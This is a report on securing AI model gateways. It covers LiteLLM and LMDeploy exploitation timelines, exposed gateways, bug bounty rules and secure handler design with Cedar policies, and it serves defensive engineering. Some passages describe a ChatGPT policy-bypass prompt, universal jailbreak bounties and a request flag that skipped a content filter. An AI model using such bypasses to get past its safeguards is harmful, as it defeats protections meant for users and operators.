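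### How soon attackers follow an advisory

The security firm Sysdig runs decoy servers and has published exact times for two flaws from April 2026. The times are in UTC:

| Event | LMDeploy (CVE-2026-33626) | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-42208) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own page | 18 April, 15:09 | 20 April, 21:14 |
| Listing in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 24 April, 16:17 |
| First attack on a decoy | 22 April, 03:35 | 26 April, 04:24 |
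| Time since the main listing | 12 hours 31 minutes | 36 hours 7 minutes |
| Time since the project's advisory | 3 days 12 hours | 5 days 7 hours |

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a toolkit for running models. A chat message could include the address of an image, and the server fetched the image without checking whether the address was private. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attacker who sent ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to get the server's cloud credentials and then searching for databases on the same machine. Version 0.12.3 blocks private addresses.

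Sysdig found no public attack code, so the attacker apparently didn't need it. The maintainers had named the faulty function and the missing check in their advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes. Sysdig argues that an advisory this detailed can serve as a prompt for a language model to write the attack. That is plausible, but Sysdig has no direct evidence that this attacker used a language model, and an experienced person could have written the attack from the same advisory.

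Attackers can also work out such details by comparing the old and new code, so leaving them out would help operators less than it seems. The details help operators judge whether the flaw affects them.

The LiteLLM flaw was an SQL injection in the code that checks access keys, so an attacker could exploit it without an account. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that the attacker immediately targeted the tables that hold provider keys and other secrets. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used any of these keys or secrets. According to STAR Labs' dates, the fixed version had been available for about a week by then, so operators who upgraded promptly were safe.

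Automatic alerts generally rely on GitHub's main database. An attacker who watched the projects' own pages could have learned of either flaw three to four days before operators who waited for an alert. Operators who relied on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would have waited even longer, since neither flaw was in it when Sysdig published its findings.

Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory appeared, so it couldn't have recorded earlier attacks. A security firm is also more likely to write about a flaw that attackers used within hours than about one they ignored. The two cases show that attacks can begin within a day or two, but they don't show how often this happens.

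Attackers also exploit flaws weeks after a fix is released. BerriAI fixed the MCP preview flaw (CVE-2026-42271) in version 1.83.7 in April. CISA added it to its catalogue in June, after attackers had exploited it, according to The Hacker News (2026). CISA has also listed the MCP login flaw (CVE-2026-59822), which Wiz says became public on 30 June. Shriki reports attacks using this flaw on Wiz's decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* adds that the activity Wiz recorded included cryptocurrency mining and attempts to steal credentials.

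Some finders give operators much longer to patch before publishing details. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that the security firm Check Point published details of two LiteLLM flaws on 13 October, roughly six months after the fixes. One was the missing role check on `/config/update`. Upgrading LiteLLM doesn't disable stolen provider keys, such as those for OpenAI. Check Point advised operators to replace their keys if an intruder might have reached the gateway before the upgrade.

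### Gateways that a patch does not close

Wiz's scan of public LiteLLM gateways, made in February 2026, found a problem that upgrading only partly solves. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) gives the exact figures. Of 3,074 gateways, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide:

- 191 had no key set, so they accepted any value.
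- 103 still used the example key.

Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a key treated every caller as an administrator. Upgrading should therefore help the first group, but it does not help the second, whose operators need to choose a new key. They can do that without upgrading.

These are configuration faults, and under LiteLLM's security policy, attacks that depend on such mistakes don't count as vulnerabilities. The policy is defensible because no developer can choose a secret for every operator. But in September the setup guide still used the example key, with a comment telling operators to replace it. The gateway would be safer if it refused to start with that key instead of relying on people to read the comment.

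Nobody knows how many gateways remain open. Wiz counted more than 85,000 LiteLLM servers in August, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, so that figure can't be compared with the February one.

An open gateway also makes other flaws more serious. LiteLLM rates CVE-2026-59821, the custom guardrail flaw, at 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs an administrator account. Wiz says the flaw gives an attacker full control inside the gateway's container. The low score fits a properly configured gateway, but anyone can be an administrator on one that uses the example key. Operators who patch only high-scoring flaws should first check that their gateway meets the conditions on which the score is based.

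### Which reports vendors pay for

A vendor's bounty rules influence which flaws people look for and which reports get attention. In 2023, Demeng Chen found a way to make ChatGPT discuss the subjects of a picture despite OpenAI's policy restricting this. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and discloses them to vendors, reported this one to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that its bounty programme did not cover flaws of this type, but that it would forward the report to the right team.

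The Zero Day Initiative then published the flaw before it was fixed. Its advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), gives two dates for the report to OpenAI, 21 November and 5 December, so OpenAI had either 22 or eight days before publication. The advisory attributes the flaw to a failure to validate text before using it as a prompt. In practice, no validation rule can recognise every wording that causes a model to break its policy. Chen was allowed to send the prompt, so the flaw weakened a safeguard but did not bypass authorization.

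OpenAI now has separate programmes for these two kinds of problem. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* explains that people who gain access to data or features beyond their permissions should report it to the Security Bug Bounty. In March, OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty for serious abuse and safety risks that may not be security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes general jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), but OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. Chen's report would probably still not qualify for the safety programme unless he could show such harm.

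Rewards for some jailbreaks are far higher than for a typical access flaw. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on every one of its biosafety test questions.

Anthropic makes a similar division. It closed its unpaid disclosure programme in May and directed all reports to its paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026). It runs a separate programme for universal jailbreaks, and in an earlier round it offered up to $25,000 for one.

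To earn a reward in the main programme, a finder must give steps that Anthropic can reproduce. This is harder when the assistant's answers vary, which is another reason to plant a marker in the test account and record every attempt.

Google seems to be shifting its priorities away from flaws like unchecked request parameters, which are usually logic errors rather than memory errors. SecurityWeek reports that Google is restructuring its rewards around complex memory errors and has temporarily stopped accepting product flaws through its open-source bounty programme.

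LiteLLM's bug bounty programme pays $500 to $3,000, but only for supply-chain attacks and for access without a valid key. Obsidian Security's attack started from an ordinary user's key, so it would earn nothing under these rules, although the firm rated the full chain 9.9 out of 10. Most flaws of this kind require an account. A bounty that pays only for attacks from outside gives people little reason to look for ways users can exceed their permissions. Dholakia and Jaffer say they plan to expand the programme.

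### More reports than fixes

A single AI scan can produce hundreds of findings, as Hacktron's tests showed, and a quick fix depends on a maintainer having time to read the report. Suppose, as an invented example, that a volunteer project receives 50 credible reports a week and can fix ten. After ten weeks, the number still waiting would be:

(50 − 10) × 10 = 400

At ten fixes a week, the project would need another 40 weeks to clear that backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The last flaw in the queue could stay open for most of a year, although the repair might be as small as Open WebUI's one-day fix.

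Large companies have more staff to fix flaws, but they also have more flaws to fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft's October 2026 updates covered a record number of CVEs, more than 1,400. Each fix also gives the organisations that run the software another update to assess and install.

People who find flaws can reduce the maintainers' work by confirming the flaw, identifying its cause and proposing a tested fix. The person who found the `bypass_filter` flaw did the first two. Maintainers could also prioritize flaws that expose keys or other users' data, since handling reports strictly in order of arrival would leave a serious one waiting behind hundreds of minor ones.

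## How providers validate parameters and enforce permissions

Developers can keep their queue of reports shorter by writing request-handling code that leaves less room for these flaws. Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant decides to rebuild its handler, the code that answers her request. The old version looked like this:

```
handle(request):
    caller  = authenticate(request)
    body    = read_json(request)
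    history = chats where account = body.account_id
    text    = history + body.messages
    if not body.skip_filter:
        check_content(text)
    return send(text, body.model, to = body.api_base, key = company_key)
```

The first line establishes that the request comes from Dana, but no later line uses `caller`. Everything after that depends on values she supplied.

### Rebuilding the chat handler

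The new handler also starts with the credential:

```
caller = authenticate(request)    # role and plan come from the company's records
```

The server takes the caller's identity from a signed login token and ignores any name, email address or role elsewhere in the request, so callers can't claim someone else's identity. *Guidelines for the Secure Deployment of RESTful Web APIs* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends web addresses such as `/api/my-orders`, which contain no user ID, so the server has to get it from the token. Some services put the role in the token too. This saves a database lookup, but a demoted administrator keeps the old role until the token expires.

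The handler then parses the request into a strict schema:

```
schema ChatRequest (no other fields):
    account_id: whole number
    model:      text, up to 60 characters
    question:   text, up to 20,000 characters

input = parse(request, ChatRequest)
```

The parser reads the query string, the body and any form data once, and rejects the request if it finds an unlisted field at any depth. Dana can no longer send `role`, `api_base` or `skip_filter`. Her client sends only the new question, and the server adds the role label.

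Later code receives only `input`, not the original request, so a check and the code it protects can't read the same request differently. In the NIST draft, Chandramouli and Butcher give an example of a URL with two values for the account to transfer money from. If the security check reads the first value and the application uses the last, a caller can pass the check by listing their own account first, then transfer money from somebody else's account listed second. The two recommend rejecting duplicates or always using the first value.

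Open WebUI is more lenient. Since the `request.state` fix, it silently ignores `bypass_filter` instead of refusing the request, according to GCVE. That is safe, but refusing unknown fields also helps honest customers. If someone misspells the name of an optional guardrail field, a lenient server will answer without the guardrail and give no warning.

NIST's main API guide, *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), recommends a different order. It advises services to authenticate, authorize and then validate, because a validation error can reveal data. For example, an error that a name is already taken reveals that another user has it. But the new handler can't check who owns an account until it has read the account number. A sensible compromise is to check only parameter names, types and lengths first, since the public documentation lists those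 anyway, and to leave any check that consults stored data until after authorization. Otherwise, an error can reveal data, as OpenAI's did when it listed `hazel-edit-6`.

Next comes the ownership check:

```
account = accounts where id = input.account_id and owner = caller
if no account: return "not found"
history = chats where account = account.id
text    = history + message(role = "user", input.question)
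```

Adding an owner condition to database queries stops the flaw that Praetorian found, as long as the check runs before any stored text enters the model's context. The NIST draft also recommends this condition. Documents, uploaded files and records fetched by tools all need an equivalent check. Some databases can add the condition to every query automatically, which helps when a developer forgets it.

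The chat handler doesn't let Dana edit stored settings, but the profile page does. It needs a list of the fields that each role may write:

```
may_write = {
    customer:      display_name
    administrator: display_name, role
}
```

The server keeps a list of the fields each caller may edit and rejects any update containing other fields, which prevents mass assignment. If a developer later adds a `credit_limit` field to the record, nobody can edit it through the profile page until someone adds it to a list.

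Services need similar limits on what callers can read. Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed that several LiteLLM endpoints used to return password hashes to any logged-in user, and that the login endpoint accepted a hash in place of the password. BerriAI removed the hashes from all responses. Checking every field separately takes a lot of work. In their 2025 guide, Chandramouli and Butcher explain that a response with five fields needs six authorization decisions instead of one, and developers have to update the permissions whenever the fields change. They expect only sophisticated organisations to do this, for their riskiest data. It takes less work to mark each field as public or internal and remove the internal ones from responses to outsiders.

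The company's engineers still need `skip_filter` for their tests, so the new code has two ways into the function that produces answers:

```
POST /chat             -> answer(caller, text, skip_filter = false)
internal test program  -> answer(caller, text, skip_filter = true)
```

The public route sets the flag itself. Customers can't reach the test program, which runs only on the company's own machines.

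The handler also has to work out which model will really answer:

```
targets = resolve(input.model)    # first choice, then any backups
targets = those in targets that caller may use
if no targets: return "not found"
```

"Standard" may be another name for a particular model, and the service may switch to a backup when that model is down. If the handler checked only the name "standard", the backup could be a model outside Dana's plan. Checking the actual models the name resolves to, including the backup, prevents this. It also prevents users from bypassing the check by spelling a model's name differently.

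Ordinary security products have had similar trouble when software interprets a value more than once. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls that let attackers bypass the login because two layers of the software interpreted the same web address differently.

Finally, the handler sends the question:

```
target = { model: "standard-2", address: "models.example", key: company_key }

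check_content(text)
return send(text, target.model, to = target.address, key = target.key)
```

An administrator stores each model's address and key together. The handler always uses them as a pair, so it can't combine the company's key with an address from the request. If the company later lets customers connect their own model servers, the entry for each server will hold that customer's address and key.

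The `send` function should also refuse redirects, which are replies that tell the sender to try another address. Otherwise, an approved server could redirect the gateway to an unapproved internal machine. The NIST draft recommends turning redirects off, following OWASP's advice on preventing SSRF. The 2025 guide also suggests running a separate gateway for each application, so that a gateway tricked into misusing a credential holds only one application's credentials.

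### Limiting outbound connections

All these rules are code, and a later change could break any of them. As a second barrier, the company can use a firewall to limit the gateway's connections to a short list of destinations, such as its database and its model provider. If a developer accidentally exposes an address field, the firewall blocks connections to any address not on the list. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend both a list in the application and a firewall. SentinelOne suggests an outbound allowlist as a workaround for CVE-2026-84377, the LiteLLM flaw that exposed provider keys through nested fields.

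The list has to name exact hosts. Many cloud companies give every customer an address under one shared domain, so a rule that allows the whole domain also allows a server that an attacker rents there.

SentinelOne's sample configuration puts host names into iptables, a Linux firewall, which looks up their IP addresses only when it loads the rule. When a provider's address changes, the gateway may lose its connection. A proxy that checks the host name on every outgoing connection avoids this problem, but it is one more thing to maintain.

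A short list of allowed addresses can't work for customers who bring their own model servers, because the company doesn't know those servers' addresses in advance. The company can send that traffic through a separate machine with no company keys and no route to the internal network. An attacker could still make this machine contact public websites, but that is much less useful than reaching the cloud metadata service.

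Network limits do nothing about a changed `account_id` or `model`, since the service handles those requests through its normal connections.

### Allowlists, denylists and compatibility

LiteLLM's ban on `api_base` failed because a denylist accepts everything its developers did not think of. According to SentinelOne, the fields involved in CVE-2026-84377 included `api_base`, `base_url`, `model_list`, `fallbacks` and `litellm_credential_name`. If each could arrive at the top level of a JSON body, inside another field, in the path or as form data, a complete ban would have to cover:

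5 fields × 4 forms = 20 combinations

That count is for each endpoint, and every new field adds as many as four more. LiteLLM had spread its checks across five source files, and none of them covered every field in every form.

Forgetting to update an allowlist is safer than forgetting to update a denylist, and much easier to discover, because a legitimate request fails and a customer complains. An outdated denylist lets a dangerous field through, usually without anyone noticing.

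LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, has a good reason to avoid strict schemas. Customers expect to use a provider's new setting as soon as it appears, but with a strict schema, the setting would fail until BerriAI added it and each operator upgraded. A strict schema could also reject requests from client libraries, because new versions add fields automatically and old ones keep sending fields that the service has retired. If a strict gateway causes enough failures, operators may turn the checks off.

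A workable compromise is to be strict about fields that the gateway acts on, and to put everything else in one container:

```
{
  "account_id": 57,
  "model": "standard",
  "question": "When does my contract end?",
  "provider_options": { ... }
}
```

The gateway chooses the model, address and key without reading `provider_options`, then forwards the contents of that field to the chosen provider. So a new setting works immediately, and an `api_base` inside `provider_options` can't change where the gateway connects.

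This is safe for a gateway used by one trusted team, but riskier for a company with many customers. Every request carries the company's key, so the provider can't distinguish Dana from the owner of account 58. If Dana put the identifier of someone else's stored conversation in the container, the provider might open that conversation for her. A company like Dana's therefore needs an allowlist of options for each provider, though it can keep the list in a settings file and update it without a new software release.

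Versioned schemas also reduce breakage because existing clients can keep using version 1 of the API while new ones use version 2. The provider then has to apply every security fix to both versions or shut version 1 down. The NIST draft warns that attackers look for old `/v1/` endpoints that are still running without the latest fixes.

### Checks in each endpoint or one central policy

The rebuilt handler contains its own permission checks. This works well for one endpoint, but a service with hundreds of endpoints needs a correct handler for each. Open WebUI's `/responses` endpoint let users bypass model restrictions because its handler had no such check.

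The alternative is to write the permission rules in one place and have every endpoint consult them. One language for such rules is Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. Here is a Cedar rule for Dana's chats:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"readChats", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

A Cedar request has a principal, an action, a resource and a context, the same four arguments as allow(caller, action, resource, context). Cedar refuses a request if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it, even when another rule permits it.

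AWS uses Cedar to control which tools an AI agent may call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against rules kept outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks spread across separate tools are hard to audit, and that instructions to the model can't enforce anything. AWS sells this gateway, but its argument is consistent with what happened at Open WebUI and LiteLLM.

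In AWS's sample rule for bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. The order size comes from the model's tool call, so the rule requires it to be at least 50 items. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

The gateway can't make every decision. According to AWS's *Policy schema constraints*, the only context a rule can use is the tool's input, and policy writers can't define new types of record. A rule could refuse a refund above $1,000, but it couldn't look up who owns chat 58 in the company's database, so the tool has to check that. An application that runs Cedar directly can supply the owner along with the request, as the rule above assumes. If the application supplies the wrong owner, Cedar will give the wrong answer even though it applies the rule correctly.

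A central check also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In their 2025 guide, Chandramouli and Butcher suggest that services behind a gateway refuse traffic from anywhere else and authorize both the calling program and its user at every step inside the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position in its API guidance, which James H announced in *New guidance on securing HTTP-based APIs* (2025). According to Security Boulevard's *Understanding the NCSC’s New API Security Guidance* (2025), the Centre recommends refusing access by default, rechecking permissions on every request and validating input at several layers.

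For most services, it is probably best to write the rules centrally and enforce them at every endpoint. Chandramouli and Butcher describe a way to make these checks hard to forget. Developers declare the permission each endpoint requires, and the company's platform won't run an application if any endpoint lacks a declaration. This requirement could have caught `/responses` before release, but people still have to review the declarations because the platform wouldn't catch one that named the wrong permission.

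### What machine-checked proofs cover

Central rules have another advantage, which is that software can analyse them. Suppose P_old is the set of requests that a company's current policy permits, and P_new is the set under a proposed change. The change grants nothing new if:

P_new ⊆ P_old

Cedar's analysis tool translates the old and new policies into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for a request the new policy allows but the old one doesn't. If the solver proves that none exists, the change doesn't allow any new requests. A test suite can't prove this because it can try only some of the possible requests.

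In an AWS example, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Many reviewers would think this makes the policy stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old policy refused. The analysis reports the new policy as more permissive.

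AWS engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the model has certain properties. This work exposed four bugs in the part of Cedar that checks policies for mistakes. The proofs don't directly cover the version that customers run, which is a separate program in Rust, so engineers test that version by giving both programs large numbers of random inputs and comparing the results. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), AWS decided against deploying the Lean program itself because few developers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and a bug in its compiler could introduce memory errors.

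In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026), who works at AWS, extended the proofs to the analysis tools by proving that five analyses are sound and complete. If an analysis reports no counterexample, none exists among requests that fit the schema, and any counterexample it reports is real. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. Modelling and proving all five analyses took one working day because Torlak reused earlier proofs. A demonstration tool found possible policy-writing mistakes in three of eight example applications.

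When AWS released an analysis tool in 2025, it said the proof ensured that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". This slightly overstates the evidence, because engineers have tested the production code against the model but have not proved the code correct.

Iammongkol and colleagues removed that gap for a much simpler policy language by generating the enforcement code from its specification. Their system packs the role, permissions, rules and request into a block of 75 bytes, and the generated code accepts the block only if:

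count < 50, and for at least one rule: path matches, method allowed, role ≥ minimum, required permissions held

The variable count is the number of requests the user has made in the past minute or so. The role and permissions come from the login session, never from the request. Unused rules contain a path that no request can match, so an empty policy refuses everything. A 245-line specification produced about 4,000 lines of C, and a solver checked that the code accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. The policy language could express the OPNsense firewall's whole access list, which has 420 paths.

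The tradeoff is a limited language. It can't match paths with wildcards, and adding an endpoint means generating the code again. More importantly for AI services, its rules can't refer to a record's owner. They could restrict an endpoint to customers, but couldn't stop Dana from requesting account 58 through that endpoint.

| System | Proved | Tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's decision engine | Properties of the Lean model, such as "forbid" overriding "permit" | Tests compare the production code with the model |
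| Cedar's policy analysis | The five analyses in Lean are sound and complete | The solver is correct; tests compare the production code with the Lean version |
| Iammongkol and colleagues' gate | The generated code enforces the policy exactly | The tools and compiler are correct, and login assigns the right role |

CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud projects, accepted Cedar in October 2025 at its "sandbox" level for early-stage projects. The analysis of policy changes will probably help most companies more than the proofs about the engine, because the flaws described so far came from missing or mistaken rules and from code that never checked the rules.

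### Getting the policy right

Proving that code enforces a policy does little good if the policy is wrong. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that reading another user's record is a flaw only if a policy forbids it.

Developers increasingly ask AI models to write policies. According to *RAISE* (2026), even the most capable models have difficulty writing a correct Cedar policy in one attempt. Vatsa and colleagues' system first breaks the requirements into small statements for a person or a second model to approve. It turns the approved statements into floors (requests the policy must allow) and ceilings (limits on what the policy may allow). A model then writes the policy and fixes any violations a verifier reports until the policy passes.

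This system produced a policy equivalent to the known correct answer on 89% of 200 tasks, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a separate test of 316 requests based on real requirements documents, the system's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly.

The remaining 11% of policies in the first test matter because a verifier can't correct a misunderstanding in the approved statements. Vatsa and colleagues describe an app where members of a band may download its album. If the vocabulary only records that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. A rule that lets customers read chats without requiring that the chats be their own has the same flaw. The reviewer has to catch such mistakes because no later step can detect them.

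Policies also change after they are verified. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming a finished policy, and looks for guarantees that still hold when rules are added. Until such methods mature, companies can rerun the analysis on every change. Torlak's tool is fast enough for this, taking less than a tenth of a second per query.

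### Tests and searches after a fix

A fixed flaw can come back when someone rewrites the code. Developers can guard against this with a regression test, which repeats the old request automatically before every release. For `skip_filter`, the test might be:

```
for each endpoint that answers chats:
    for each place in (query string, body, nested field, form data):
        send skip_filter = true there, as an ordinary customer
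        expect: the filter did not let the test phrase through
```

The test checks what the filter did, not whether the server returned an error, because a service that ignores unknown fields, as Open WebUI now does, would accept the request harmlessly. Developers should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, because otherwise a server that refuses every request would pass.

The tests have to run on the finished build. STAR Labs found that one LiteLLM build lacked a fix that BerriAI had already written. Running a regression test for that fix on the build would have revealed the omission before release.

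Developers also need to look for the same mistake elsewhere. Obsidian Security describes the `allowed_routes` flaw as "Same hole, many doors", and its researchers found the unprotected guardrail endpoints while following up on that flaw.

The most reliable way to search the code is to start from the dangerous operation and work backwards. For `allowed_routes`, developers list every line that writes the field, and for SSRF, every line that opens a connection. Searching only for the endpoint in the original report finds much less. Developers can then replace the separate checks with one shared function, so there is less code to search next time.

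The list also has to include forgotten endpoints. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend keeping an inventory of every API, including undocumented debugging APIs and old ones awaiting removal, and scanning regularly for any that are missing.

### Emergency switches and staged rollout

If attackers are already using a flaw, the company may need to act before the fix is ready. An emergency switch can turn off one feature, such as document uploads, while the rest of the service keeps running. The 2025 NIST guide also recommends being able to block individual users by credential or network address during an incident.

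The emergency switch should disable the feature and never a security check. It belongs in the server's settings, where only administrators can change it. If a request could set it, users could change it themselves, as they could with `skip_filter`.

SentinelOne suggests that LiteLLM operators who can't upgrade immediately use another gateway or firewall to reject nested and bracketed versions of the dangerous fields. This is another denylist with the same weaknesses, so it makes sense for a few days but not as a permanent fix.

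Stricter validation can break legitimate clients, so companies often introduce it in stages. At first, the server only logs the requests it would refuse. The company can then warn affected customers, as Snowflake did before it enforced its model restrictions everywhere, and start refusing those requests later. This is reasonable for a field that has no effect, but companies need to immediately block a field that exposes other people's data, even if some clients fail.

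Updating servers one at a time is also less suitable for security fixes than for new features. Suppose a company has updated nine of its ten servers, and each request goes to one of them at random. An attacker who sends ten requests reaches the old server at least once with probability:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The company is exposed until every server has the fix, so it should test briefly on a small group and then finish the rollout quickly.

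If operators roll back an update that causes problems, they also lose its security fix. Putting the fix in a small release of its own makes a rollback less likely. BerriAI did something similar for CVE-2026-84377 by fixing it in version 1.88.6 as well as 1.96.2, so operators on 1.88 could get the fix without moving to 1.96.
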